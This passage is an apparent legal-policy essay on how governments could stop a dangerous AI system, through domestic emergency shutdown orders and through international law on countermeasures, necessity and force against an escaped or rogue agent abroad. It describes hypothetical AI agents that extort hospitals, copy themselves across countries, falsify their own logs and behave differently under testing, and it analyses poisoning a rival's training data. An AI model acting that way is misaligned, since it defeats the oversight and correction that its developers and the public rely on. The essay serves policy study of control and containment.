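### Removing malicious software and grounding aircraft

American courts have authorised narrow measures against harmful programs on other people's computers. In April 2011 a federal court in Connecticut let the Justice Department replace the servers that controlled Coreflood, a program that stole passwords and had infected around two million computers. When infected computers in the United States contacted the new servers for instructions, the servers sent the program a command to stop. The program started again whenever a computer rebooted, so the servers had to keep sending the command. The FBI deleted the program only from the computers of owners who agreed in writing.

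In its 2021 operation on email servers, the FBI no longer waited for the owners' consent and told them afterwards. The agents copied each malicious program as evidence before deleting it. They did not repair the flaw that had let the hackers in or look for other malicious software.

Private companies can use the courts in a similar way. In 2010 Microsoft persuaded a federal court in Virginia to cut off 277 internet addresses used by Waledac, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. Perez notes that investigators must first find the infrastructure for such operations to work, and that the harm may continue until they do.

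Grounding aircraft is a much broader measure. A regulator acts without asking a judge and stops every aircraft of one type, including those that might be sound. Besides the 737 MAX, the FAA grounded the Boeing 787 in January 2013 after lithium-ion batteries failed on two aircraft. Perez points out that neither order required the accident investigation to finish before the fleet could return. Airlines had to complete an approved repair. The FAA accepted Boeing's redesigned battery in April 2013, although investigators had not established exactly what had gone wrong. The new design insulated the cells better from one another and put the battery in a steel enclosure that vented smoke outside the aircraft, so that a fire would do little damage whatever had started it.

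The malware cases are a better model for copies of an escaped system, because a judge approves the action in advance, the order targets particular software, and the owner's computer goes on working. The grounding of aircraft better fits a commercial AI service with a known developer and a suspected fault. The 787 case also suggests that a developer might be allowed to restart its service without fully explaining why its model misbehaved, if it can prove that the same behaviour would now be contained. This is harder to prove for an AI system than for a battery, because an AI system may behave differently when it is being tested.

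The comparison with aircraft is also limited because an AI model's customers may be less able than airlines to switch products or suspend service. Airlines could replace some grounded aircraft with other types and cancel the remaining flights. A hospital that has built its admissions system around one model may have no replacement, and it can't stop admitting patients.

### What the order should say

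Perez proposes that an emergency order identify the activity to be stopped, limit disruption to other users and state its reasons. It should expire after a short period unless officials show again that it is necessary. The recipient also needs a way to check that the order is genuine and that the sender has the authority to issue it. Otherwise a criminal could shut down a company's systems by impersonating an official.

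An order should specify what evidence the recipient must keep and, where possible, when to copy it. Cutting the power first may destroy or corrupt the logs that investigators need. When there is time, it is better to cut off the agent's outside accounts and tools, copy its logs, messages and weights, and then stop the machines. If harm is spreading quickly, officials may have to accept the loss of some evidence. They should also require records from the cloud company and the network operator, because an agent can falsify its own logs. A copy of a dangerous model is a hazard, so the order should name a custodian and specify who may open the copy.

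Deletion should come last, because deleting a model before a hearing could destroy the evidence without reliably removing the danger. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, ordered a photo company called Everalbum to delete facial-recognition algorithms built with its users' pictures. The order relied on the company's sworn statement that it had complied. Perez notes that outsiders cannot easily confirm such a deletion, since weights are quick to copy.

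An order to shut down an AI agent should say who takes over each of its tasks and what happens to payments and instructions it has already scheduled. Stopping a machine can be dangerous if nobody considers what depends on it. In July 2013, a train loaded with crude oil was parked on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. Its engineer had set too few hand brakes, so the train also depended on air brakes supplied by a running locomotive. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air brakes slowly lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. Shutting down an AI agent that balances a power grid or doses patients could pose a similar problem.

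**Dependent services.** Officials should ask the developer and the cloud company which hospitals, utilities and banks rely on the system, and warn them before the shutdown unless a warning would increase the danger. The order could let a hospital keep an earlier version of the model or one without outside access, provided the version it keeps does not have the fault. Perez would require essential services to maintain a defined minimum during an interruption, such as enough capacity to triage patients, authorise payments or supply water. He finds that existing continuity rules do not require them to be able to work without AI. An order cannot create that ability immediately, so governments have to require and test it beforehand. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, similarly argues for investing in resilience now, because in some scenarios people could not regain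 control at all.

The order should set the conditions for restarting by naming the fault the developer must correct, the test that would show it is corrected, and the person who decides. The developer should not certify its own repair. The required standard has to be achievable, and perfect resistance to jailbreaks probably isn't. A restart can begin with a small group of users, as it did with Mythos 5, although no statute required that.

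Officials should also face a deadline for testing a repaired model. The effects of the 2010 deepwater drilling ban lasted much longer than the ban. Perez cites research that found permits for deepwater drilling fell by about 71% and some 60,000 jobs disappeared on the Gulf Coast. Rigs left for other waters, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. An AI developer could also lose its customers permanently while it waited for officials to test its repair, so the order should specify how many days they have and what happens if they miss the deadline.

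## Acting against an AI system in another country without force

Suppose the extortion agent from the worked case runs in a data centre abroad. A private firm still operates it, and it is still breaking into hospitals and utilities in the country that wants to stop it (the victim state). The government of the country hosting the data centre (the host state) refuses to switch off the firm's machines, and the victim state's courts cannot force it to. The victim state's engineers might be able to disable the agent over the internet, but doing so would interfere with computers on another state's territory.

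The usual starting point for such a case is the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of them as customary law, which binds states because they generally follow it and accept it as law.

### Asking for help or permission

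The victim state should first ask the host state to stop the agent, which the host can do by using its own law and sending its police to the data centre. Even a failed request is useful, because once the host government has the machines' addresses and the evidence of the break-ins, it can no longer say it did not know about them. The victim state can also ask the data centre's owner, who may switch the machines off.

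A host state that lacks the skill to stop the agent may let foreign engineers do it. Under Article 20, valid consent makes an otherwise unlawful act lawful towards the state that gave it, if the act stays within the limits of that consent. An authorised official must give the consent freely and clearly. The victim state can't presume that the host would have agreed if asked, and the data centre's owner can't consent on the host's behalf. Permission to disable the agent would not cover copying the payments company's records from the same building or attacking a copy of the agent in a third country.

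Getting permission during an attack may take too long, so it would help to agree on some measures beforehand. ICT4Peace (2026), a foundation that works on technology and security, proposes a narrow binding agreement on loss of control and on the misuse of advanced AI for biological, cyber or military harm. The proposal is modelled on the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on shared standards only for banks whose failure would endanger the global system. Such an agreement could include advance consent to specific emergency measures, but a government that hoped to use AI against its rivals would have little reason to sign.

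### Sanctions and other unfriendly acts

A state may always take unfriendly measures, known as retorsion, that break none of its legal obligations. The International Law Commission's examples include embargoes, limits on diplomatic relations and the withdrawal of voluntary aid. The victim state does not have to prove that the host state did anything wrong. It could stop chip sales to the host's companies, or forbid its own software firms to serve the data centre.

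Some sanctions break obligations. A member of the World Trade Organization needs the organisation's authorisation before it suspends trade concessions in response to another member's breach of the trade rules, although a government in this position would probably invoke the security exception. Freezing the bank accounts of the firm that runs the agent is usually straightforward, but freezing the host state's assets may breach several agreements at once, and the victim state would then need a further justification.

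Sanctions also work slowly. A chip embargo does not stop an agent running on chips already installed, so it is a better response to a government that has tolerated reckless developers for years than to an attack that will be over in ten days.

### Whether a remote shutdown breaks international law

If the host still refuses, the victim state may consider disabling the agent remotely. It needs a legal excuse only if disabling the agent would breach an obligation, and states disagree about whether it would.

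Sovereignty gives a state exclusive authority over its territory, so the victim state clearly may not send its police into a data centre in another country. States disagree about whether sovereignty also restricts remote cyber operations. The United Kingdom has argued since 2018 that sovereignty is not a separate rule against them. France holds that any unauthorised entry by another state into French computer systems may breach its sovereignty, and the African Union adopted a similarly strict position in 2024. Germany accepts that there is a rule but does not count negligible effects as breaches. The United States has avoided committing itself, and its 2018 cyber strategy, which *The Plea of Necessity* quotes, calls for "defending forward", or disrupting hostile activity close to its source. Sayapin (2026), in *International Law for a Fragile World*, attributes states' uneven practice as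 much to strategic ambiguity as to legal conviction.

Disabling the agent would therefore be unlawful on the French view unless a legal excuse applied, and probably lawful on the British view. The breach would be clearer if the operation also interrupted public services. That risk is growing because AI is beginning to underpin key sectors, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state* (2026) observes. A model that looks like one company's product may also process a foreign government's benefit claims.

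All these states accept the ban on intervention, which forbids a state to coerce another over matters that the other may decide for itself, such as its economic or foreign policy. Stopping a privately run AI agent used for extortion does not coerce the host state over its policy, but threatening to disable the host's banks unless it outlaws frontier models would.

A careful shutdown would also fall short of a use of force. Schmitt and Pakkam (2024) found in *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum* that every state that has addressed the question judges a cyber operation by its consequences, and that states widely agree that substantial harm to people or extensive damage to objects counts as force. An operation that caused such harm would have to be justified as self-defence or authorised by the UN Security Council. Because so many states would regard even a careful shutdown as a breach of sovereignty,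 a cautious government should assume that it needs a legal excuse.

### Whether the host state has done anything wrong

One possible excuse is the countermeasure, which is available only against a state that has itself broken international law. The break-ins would count as the host's own acts if its intelligence service ran the agent, but a private firm's acts count only if the state directed or controlled them. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) stresses that this test is demanding. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) held in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986) that even financing and equipping a rebel force and helping to choose its targets did not make the United States responsible for everything the rebels did. The extortion agent's break-ins are therefore not the host state's acts.

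The host state may still be responsible for failing to stop harm that others cause from its territory. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The ICJ held Albania responsible without deciding who had laid the mines, because Albania must have known about them and had given no warning. The judgment is the classic source of the duty of due diligence, under which a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate other states' rights.

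The reasoning extends fairly easily to a private AI system, because the duty depends on what the host state knew and could have done, not on who or what caused the harm. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* says the duty "arguably" covers harm from AI agents, whether they malfunction or someone misuses them. It also identifies a weakness, which is that states are usually responsible only for foreseeable harm, and an agent's actions may be unpredictable.

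Unpredictability is a poor defence for the host state once the victim state has reported an attack in progress. It is a better defence against the complaint that the host should never have let the firm run the agent, but it is weakening. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that three of its models had broken into three websites during testing, according to The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*. The law professor Ryan Calo told the newspaper that it should now be easier to prove that such an incident could have been anticipated. He was discussing companies, but public reports of these incidents would also make it harder for a government to plead ignorance.

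A more serious problem is that states disagree on whether due diligence binds them in cyberspace. Norway and the Netherlands treat it as an obligation. Israel and the United Kingdom doubt that customary international law yet includes a binding rule for cyber operations. In 2015, a UN group of government experts listed due diligence among voluntary norms. A host state that shared the British view could say that its refusal was lawful, even if unhelpful.

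Where the duty applies, states must make a reasonable effort but need not succeed. Luo (2026) suggests that they could do this by regulating cloud companies, which can identify their customers, keep records and cut off access. The companies would answer to the regulator, and only the state would be responsible under international law. Sayapin goes further, proposing that the law be changed to require states to assess and reduce technological risks continuously, before any harm occurs. A host state probably does not breach the existing duty merely by having no AI legislation, but it probably does if it receives a detailed request and does nothing.

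### Countermeasures

A countermeasure is an act, short of force, that would normally be unlawful but that a state may take to make another state stop breaking international law. *Cyber countermeasures against an enabling State*, from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn (CCDCOE), analyses a case much like this one, in which one state ignores another's request for help against interference with air traffic control and the requesting state responds with cyber measures. The paper first examines whether ignoring the request breached a legal duty, because without a breach there would be no grounds for countermeasures.

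The International Law Commission sets several conditions on countermeasures. The victim state must call on the host to meet its obligations, announce that it will take countermeasures and offer to negotiate. It may skip the announcement and the offer if it must act urgently to preserve its rights, for instance because the agent might detect the plan and copy itself elsewhere. The countermeasures must not involve force or violate fundamental human rights. They must be proportionate to the injury and as reversible as possible, and they must end once the host complies.

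The ICJ applied the proportionality condition in a dispute over the Danube. Hungary had abandoned a dam project it had agreed by treaty to build with Czechoslovakia, which responded by diverting most of the river. In 1997 the court found that Hungary had broken the treaty but that the diversion was unlawful, because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a common resource. By the same reasoning, disabling the firm's machines could be proportionate, but disconnecting the whole host country from the internet would not be.

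The condition about purpose is harder to meet. A countermeasure must aim to make the host comply, but a victim state that disables the agent itself is doing what the host should have done. Its legal case would be stronger if it blocked the agent's connections, told the host how to restore them, and offered to restore them once the host had secured the machines. Deleting the model would be hard to defend because nobody could reverse it. The measure also need not resemble the breach, so the victim state could suspend an aviation agreement and keep the host's airlines out. That would clearly put pressure on the host, though again slowly.

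A state that takes countermeasures does so at its own risk. The Czech Republic holds that an injured state need not disclose its evidence, but must identify the responsible state with sufficient certainty and may itself break the law if it is mistaken. A state responding to an AI agent could well blame the wrong state, because the agent can falsify logs and route its work through several countries.

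A small state might want a more capable ally to carry out the operation. The International Law Commission left open whether states that are not themselves injured may take countermeasures, calling state practice on the question "embryonic". Estonia has since argued that they may, and France that they may not.

### The plea of necessity

A state cannot justify its action as a countermeasure if the host country has done nothing wrong, for example because it tried to stop the agent and failed. Countermeasures also do not excuse harm to other countries. The Texas Law Review article *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* gives the example of a state that shuts down foreign infrastructure on which a whole region's communications depend. In such cases the state can still plead necessity, which does not require anyone to have broken the law.

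In March 1967 the oil tanker *Torrey Canyon*, registered in Liberia, ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters. After other remedies failed, the British government bombed the ship to burn the remaining oil. It gave no legal justification but stressed the extreme danger, and no state protested. The International Law Commission treats the episode as support for the plea of necessity. It is an imperfect precedent for acting against a data centre in another country, because the wreck was not on another state's territory.

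Article 25 allows a state to plead necessity only if its act is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and does not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state or of the international community. Keeping hospitals and power stations running would count as an essential interest, but saving a few companies from extortion payments probably would not.

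The peril must be an established fact, not just a possibility. In the Danube case, Hungary argued that the dams would ruin its environment and drinking water. The ICJ accepted that a distant peril can be imminent if it is certain and inevitable, but it found Hungary's fears too uncertain. A state may rely on the evidence reasonably available at the time, even if some doubt remains. An agent already inside a power company's control system might meet this standard, but a foreign laboratory whose next model might escape would not, since experts disagree about whether such a model would cause a catastrophe.

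The requirement that there be no other way is just as strict. The plea fails if another lawful method would work, even if it is more expensive or less convenient. If the utilities could protect themselves by disconnecting for two days and repairing their software, the victim state would have to accept the expense and disruption.

A state also loses the plea of necessity if it contributed substantially to the danger, as the ICJ found Hungary had. This condition matters a great deal for AI because most frontier developers work in a few countries. If the agent's model came from a company in the victim state, and that state's regulators had ignored warnings about it, the host state could reply that the victim state had helped create the emergency. Years of inaction might be enough to defeat the plea, though an incidental oversight would not.

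A successful plea of necessity covers a state only while the peril lasts, and the state may still owe compensation for the damage. Germany said in 2021 that necessity may sometimes allow a state to resort to "active counter-operations" when neither countermeasures nor self-defence is available (quoted in CCDCOE's *Plea of necessity*). Sweden expects the plea to succeed only rarely, which is closer to how courts have ruled.

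Sanctions that break no obligation are available whatever the host has done. The two excuses depend much more on the facts.

| Situation | Countermeasures | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| The host knows about a private agent's attacks and refuses to act | Available if due diligence binds the host | Available if the peril is grave and nothing else works |
| The host tries to stop the agent and fails | Unavailable | The same, provided the host's help is not enough |
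| The host's own agency runs the agent | Available in response to the break-ins themselves | Rarely needed |
| The system is dangerous but has attacked nobody | Probably unavailable | Available only if the harm is practically certain |

### Sabotaging a rival's training data

The last row of the table describes most rivalry over AI. A government may fear what a competitor's laboratory will build but be unable to point to any wrong. One way to slow the laboratory is data poisoning, secretly corrupting the data a model learns from so that the finished model performs badly.

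The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, by the law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, examines whether the United States could lawfully sabotage China's AI by poisoning its data. They conclude that China's AI research is extremely unlikely to count as an armed attack and in most cases is not an unlawful intervention, so it gives the United States no right to self-defence and rarely any right to take countermeasures. The sabotage would therefore have to be lawful in itself, and they think it could be. Poisoning data would probably not amount to force, and they find no rule that forbids cyber sabotage as such, just as none forbids espionage. It would become an unlawful intervention if the aim were to dictate China's actions or deprive it of a choice that international law reserves to it. They say they are not recommending such operations.

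Their conclusion is open to challenge. They test sabotage against the bans on force and intervention but not against a separate rule of sovereignty, so a government that accepts the French or African position would reject it. Their distinction about coercion is also hard to maintain. States normally decide for themselves whether to develop advanced AI, and poisoning the data is meant to stop China from carrying out that decision. A minor nuisance might escape the ban on intervention, but an operation that set the programme back by years would look much more like coercion.

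A state that sabotages an AI system may also lose control of the consequences. Corn and Jensen recall that in the early 1980s the United States supplied the Soviet Union with doctored software that eventually led to a major pipeline disaster. A poisoned model could be used to control a chemical plant. If the sabotage then caused deaths, states that judge cyber operations by their effects could call it a use of force.

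### The claimed duty to regulate catastrophic risk

Druzin and colleagues claim that states already have a duty to regulate AI's risk to human survival. They derive it partly from human-rights law, which obliges states to protect life as well as not to take it. If they are right, a state that hosts a dangerous AI system may break the law by failing to regulate it.

Human-rights law requires states to control AI companies, although it does not bind the companies directly. Several decisions support parts of this argument. The European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible in 2008 for failing to protect residents from deadly mudslides, so the threat need not come from a person. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, requires states to act against reasonably foreseeable threats to life, even if nobody has died. The Inter-American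 Court of Human Rights has said that a state can be responsible when activities on its territory cause significant damage to people abroad. States must also have rules on the licensing, security and supervision of dangerous activities.

The argument is much less secure for extinction than for mudslides. In one of the cases that Druzin and colleagues cite, inhabitants of low-lying Australian islands complained about rising seas. The Committee considered harm that might come 10 to 15 years later but found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders. A government could likewise argue that it still has time to protect people from AI. China, moreover, has signed the covenant but not ratified it. Druzin and colleagues reply that the right to life also binds states as customary law, but it is far from settled whether customary law includes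 a duty to regulate speculative risks.

Even if the duty exists, it gives other states little power to act. It falls mainly on the state where the AI system is, and that state may choose how to fulfil it, so a foreign government could demand effective regulation but not the shutdown of a particular system. Other states might be entitled to declare a breach and call for it to stop. To take countermeasures, they would still have to meet the conditions for them, and states that had suffered no injury would again depend on a right that the Commission left undecided. The victim state's duty to protect its own population gives it no new powers abroad either, because it only obliges the state to use the lawful powers it already has.

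The argument better supports a demand for information. In 2001 Ireland asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to stop the United Kingdom from opening a nuclear fuel plant on the Irish Sea. The tribunal declined, but held that "prudence and caution" required the two governments to exchange information about the plant's risks and work out how to deal with them. A state worried about a foreign AI laboratory could request similar information long before it had grounds for stronger action.

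## When force may be used across borders

If the host state refuses to help and sanctions or countermeasures fail, the victim state might consider bombing the data centre or permanently wrecking its machines with a cyber operation. Either would be a use of force, and the law on force is much stricter than the law on remote shutdowns. A state that meets the requirements for using force must still choose a target that is lawful under the law of armed conflict.

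### The ban on force and the Security Council

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids "the threat or use of force" against another state's territory or political independence, or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, explains that "force" here means armed force, whatever the weapon. The European Union, New Zealand and Costa Rica include cyber operations that do physical harm, and also those that do not if their effects are comparable to those of a conventional attack. Norway would include an operation that crippled another country's banks. Buchan thinks that goes too far, because the ban is meant to prevent violence.

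Unless the host government consents, the UN Charter allows force only in self-defence or when the Security Council authorises it. *Chapter VII* of the Charter lets the Council decide whether there is a threat to the peace, then impose sanctions under Article 41 or authorise military action under Article 42, even if no attack has occurred. In 2014 the Council declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to the peace, so it could probably do the same for an AI system that was spreading across borders.

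A Security Council resolution needs nine of fifteen votes, and China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto it. The Council might authorise force against a small state that sheltered an escaped AI system, but it would not do so against the United States or China, where most frontier developers are. A government that wanted to strike either country would therefore have to claim self-defence.

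### The conditions for self-defence

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself, or an ally that asks for help, "if an armed attack occurs". The right lasts until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace, and the state must immediately report its actions to the Council.

In its *Nicaragua* judgment, the ICJ reserved the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects, and excluded minor border incidents. The United States has long rejected this distinction and claims a right to defend itself against any unlawful use of force. A cyberattack that destroyed the machinery in one small factory might therefore justify a forcible response under the American view but not under the court's.

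Article 51 does not mention attacks that have yet to begin. Governments that claim a right to act before an attack usually rely on the *Caroline* dispute. In December 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamer supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later told Britain that it had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

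Webster's words became the classic test of imminence. Some states and scholars read the Charter as allowing self-defence only once an attack has started. Others, including the American and British governments, use a looser test that also considers how grave the attack would be and whether this is the state's last good chance to prevent it, even if nobody knows exactly when it will come.

Necessity requires that peaceful alternatives, including diplomacy, be unavailable or exhausted. Proportionality limits the defending state to the force it needs to end or prevent the attack, which may be more or less than the attacker used. The right to respond with force ends once the attack is over. *The Best Available Self-Defense* (Khachatryan, 2026) applies this rule to July 2026, when Iranian forces struck three tankers during a ceasefire and the United States bombed Iran the same night. It argues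 that force used in response to a completed breach is a reprisal, which international law prohibits. By the same rule, a state could not bomb a data centre a week after its operator had permanently shut down a destructive agent.

### A system that is already causing destruction

The extortion agent in the worked case would not justify force, because stealing money is not an armed attack. Suppose instead that it cuts off a region's electricity for days and hundreds of hospital patients die. If a foreign air force caused the same deaths by bombing power stations, few governments would hesitate to call it an armed attack.

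The victim state's claim is strongest if the host's armed forces sent the agent to cause the blackout. It is less certain if they sent the agent only to spy on the grid and the agent unexpectedly caused the blackout. According to Buchan, most scholars who have considered intention think a state breaches Article 2(4) only if it meant to use force against the state it hit. Under that reading, the unintended blackout would not be a use of force. Buchan disagrees, arguing that the ban does not depend on fault, so a government is still responsible when its AI does something the government did not intend.

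Buchan's reading would discourage governments from releasing software whose behaviour they cannot predict. But it concerns the ban on force in Article 2(4), and a victim that wants to strike back must also show an armed attack under Article 51. In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, the ICJ counted against the United States its failure to prove that Iran had laid a particular mine to harm American ships. A state that suffered an accidental blackout could face the same objection.

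If a private firm runs the agent, the victim must either connect the attack to the host state or argue that no connection is necessary. Under the *Nicaragua* judgment, the state must have sent the attackers or been substantially involved in the attack, and supplying them is not enough, as Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”* points out. A government that merely refuses to switch off a company's machines has done less than a government that supplies attackers.

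The victim could instead rely on the "unwilling or unable" doctrine. It allows a state to use force against a private group on another state's territory if the group has carried out an armed attack and the territorial state will not or cannot stop it. The United States invoked the doctrine in 2014 to justify bombing Islamic State in Syria without the Syrian government's consent. Supporters point out that Article 51 does not specify who must commit the armed attack. Mexico and Brazil are among the states that have objected to the doctrine. In a 2004 advisory opinion, the ICJ described Article 51 as dealing with an attack by one state against another.

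Even a government that accepts the doctrine would have to stretch it to cover an AI system. Islamic State consists of people who mean to attack, but if the firm has lost control of its agent, perhaps nobody meant the patients to die, and the law treats the agent as an object. The victim state could reasonably argue from the purpose of Article 51 that its people need protection whatever caused the blackout, but no court has accepted that argument.

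Necessity may be harder to establish than the attacker's identity. Bombing the building would be unlawful if the victim could end the attack by disconnecting its power stations from the internet, persuading the data centre's owner to act, or disabling the machines remotely. A strike would also be hard to call necessary if copies of the agent in other countries could continue the attack.

The victim would need a separate justification for striking each of those countries. Khachatryan makes a similar point about Iran's response to the American and Israeli attack of February 2026. Iran fired at US bases in the Gulf, but its drones also hit a gas complex in Abu Dhabi and a hotel in Dubai. He considers the strikes on those civilian sites indefensible, because self-defence does not justify striking states that did not attack.

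### A system that is gathering resources

An escaped system that has rented servers, opened bank accounts and copied itself to a dozen countries may have broken many laws, but it has not yet attacked anyone, even though it could do harm. Buchan notes that states do not treat even planting attack-capable software in a foreign network as a use of force.

The argument for striking anyway depends on the looser view of imminence. A system with enough copies might become impossible to stop, so the last good chance to act could come weeks before any attack. But the looser view still requires evidence that an attack is coming, and the fact that a system has rented servers does not show what it will do with them. Messages in which the system planned to disable a power grid might be enough, but a general theory that capable systems seek power would not be, because it would justify striking any capable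 system anywhere.

The victim would also struggle to show necessity, because police in the dozen countries could switch off the copies if they had the addresses, and those countries' governments would have their own reasons to cooperate. If a government refused, the Security Council would be a more promising route than self-defence. No permanent member would have an obvious interest in protecting a system that nobody controlled, unless it hoped to capture the system.

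### A rival state training a superintelligent system

A superintelligent system would be substantially smarter than humans at every intellectual task. A government that learned a rival was training one might fear that the rival would attack or lose control of the system. Striking first would be preventive action, since the danger would still be some way off.

The closest precedent is Israel's bombing of Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor near Baghdad, on 7 June 1981. Israel said it had acted in self-defence to keep Iraq from building nuclear weapons. Twelve days later all fifteen members of the UN Security Council, including the United States, voted for *Resolution 487 (1981)*, which condemned the attack as a "clear violation of the Charter", recognised Iraq's right to a peaceful nuclear programme and said Iraq was entitled to redress. The Council imposed no sanctions on Israel.

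In explaining its vote, the United States said there was no evidence that Iraq had launched or was planning an attack. It added that "the military capacity to injure or even to destroy another State" was not a sufficient basis for defensive force. By the same reasoning, a state would not be entitled to attack a rival's AI laboratory merely because its system might one day be more dangerous than a nuclear weapon.

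The Osirak resolution relied partly on the fact that Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and that international inspectors were satisfied with its reactor. No comparable inspectors visit AI laboratories, so a worried government would have less reason to trust a rival's assurances. The lack of inspectors is a reason to ask for inspections, but it is not evidence of a planned attack. A government that has not asked for inspections will find it hard to show that it has exhausted peaceful means.

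The claim of self-defence is weaker still when the feared harm is an accident, because a state that is about to have an accident is not about to attack anyone. The risk of an accident does strengthen the practical case for stopping a superintelligent system before it exists. Unlike a nuclear weapon, which does nothing until somebody decides to use it, such a system might escape and kill people against its developer's wishes.

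A government that feared for its people's survival might look for a legal ground beyond Article 51. Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026) describes a right of self-preservation that states claimed in the nineteenth century to justify preventive attacks and interference in their neighbours' affairs. Many scholars think the Charter abolished it. The best modern support for such a right is a 1996 advisory opinion in which the ICJ could not decide whether a state might lawfully use nuclear weapons when its survival was at stake. But that passage concerned which weapons a state may use in self-defence, not whether it may strike before anyone attacks. The essay also warns that states could easily abuse such a right. For example, two AI powers could each invoke it to justify force against the other's laboratories.

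### What the strikes on Iran changed

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities and other targets on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. In a letter to the Security Council, which Just Security quotes, Israel cited an "existential and imminent threat" from Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) argues that the strikes were unlawful because Iran was neither carrying out an armed attack nor about to begin one.

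The two countries attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Nearly 900 strikes in twelve hours killed its supreme leader and many of its senior commanders. Israel's defence minister called the operation pre-emptive, according to Middle East Eye, and President Trump claimed that Iran had been about to attack first. Trump's claim was hard to reconcile with the 2025 strikes, which by most accounts had set back Iran's nuclear programme. The Jerusalem Institute of Justice's *Legal Position* (2026) nevertheless defends the operation as pre-emptive self-defence against an imminent threat.

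The American government soon changed its argument. In the United States' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026), Ambassador Michael Waltz told the Council that the operation was the latest stage of an existing armed conflict. The US State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), which its legal adviser issued on 21 April, developed this claim and said the government was not relying on imminence. According to the memorandum, a state already in a conflict does not have to justify each new operation separately.

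Just Security replies that the ongoing-conflict argument confuses whether two states are at war with who had the right to start the war. Russia was arguably already in conflict with Ukraine in February 2022, but that did not make its invasion legal. Trump had also declared the June 2025 war officially over. Even if the argument is sound, it would do little to justify a strike on a rival's AI laboratory, because the United States and China are not in an armed conflict that a strike could continue.

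A footnote in the memorandum that is more relevant to AI argues that the last effective chance to prevent a nuclear attack by a hostile regime would come before the regime obtained the weapon. A government could make the same argument about a superintelligent system. But the footnote is about a "self-avowedly hostile actor", and the memorandum relies on decades of alleged Iranian attacks. It does not suggest that a powerful technology alone would justify force.

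Other governments reacted far more mildly in 2026 than they had in 1981. Canada and Australia supported the operation within hours. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said that classifying it under international law would have little effect. Belgium's foreign minister conceded that it did not comply with the rules but called it justified for global security. Spain and Italy denied that it was legal, and China and Russia condemned it. On 11 March the Security Council voted thirteen to none to demand that Iran stop attacking its neighbours. The resolution did not mention the strikes that had started the war, an omission Khachatryan attributes to the American veto.

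These reactions did not create a right to preventive force. Customary law would change only if states accepted such strikes as lawful, and a minister who calls an operation justified but illegal has not accepted it as lawful. The political risk of such a strike has fallen, however. A government that bombed a foreign AI laboratory today would be unlikely to face the unanimous condemnation that followed Osirak, particularly if it were a permanent member of the Security Council or a close ally of one.

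### A treaty that would allow "Protective Actions"

Some people who expect superintelligence to be catastrophic want states to agree in advance on when they may use force to stop it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a treaty. The paper was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the technology. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned any training run using more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, about a quarter of the proposal's estimate for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025.

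Article XII of the draft lets any party take "Protective Actions" against a state or other actor, including one that never signed. The party needs credible evidence that the target is conducting, or "imminently intends to conduct", activities aimed at developing or deploying superintelligence in violation of the agreement. It may then sabotage the work through cyber operations, seize chips, or destroy them by military action. A state that withdraws from the treaty can still be a target.

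The draft treaty requires Protective Actions to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, the acting state must first try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It may not annex territory or use the action as a pretext for regime change. It must publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and the treaty's Executive Council reviews every action afterwards. Scher and colleagues argue that spelling out these rules would deter violations better than leaving the threat of force unstated, as most arms control agreements do.

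Several of the safeguards are weaker than they look. A state can skip the peaceful measures by declaring an emergency, and it never needs the Executive Council's permission to act. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so it might often review its own members' strikes. An online version of the draft, If Anyone Builds It's *Article XII*, would also require the council to report its reviews to a conference of all the parties, which would give smaller states more information. Under both versions, the acting state must limit harm to civilians only where practical and "subject to mission requirements". The law of armed conflict is stricter because it forbids attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians, even if the mission requires those attacks.

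The main legal weakness of Article XII of Scher and colleagues' draft is that it rests on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. The draft declares that developing superintelligence anywhere threatens every party, and that self-defence may therefore require pre-emptive action. But Article 51 requires an armed attack, or at least an imminent one. The draft instead requires the prohibited work to be imminent, and that work could begin years before any harm. The draft's precedents include Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and the June 2025 strikes on Iran. These show that states sometimes act this way, but they do not establish that the law allows it.

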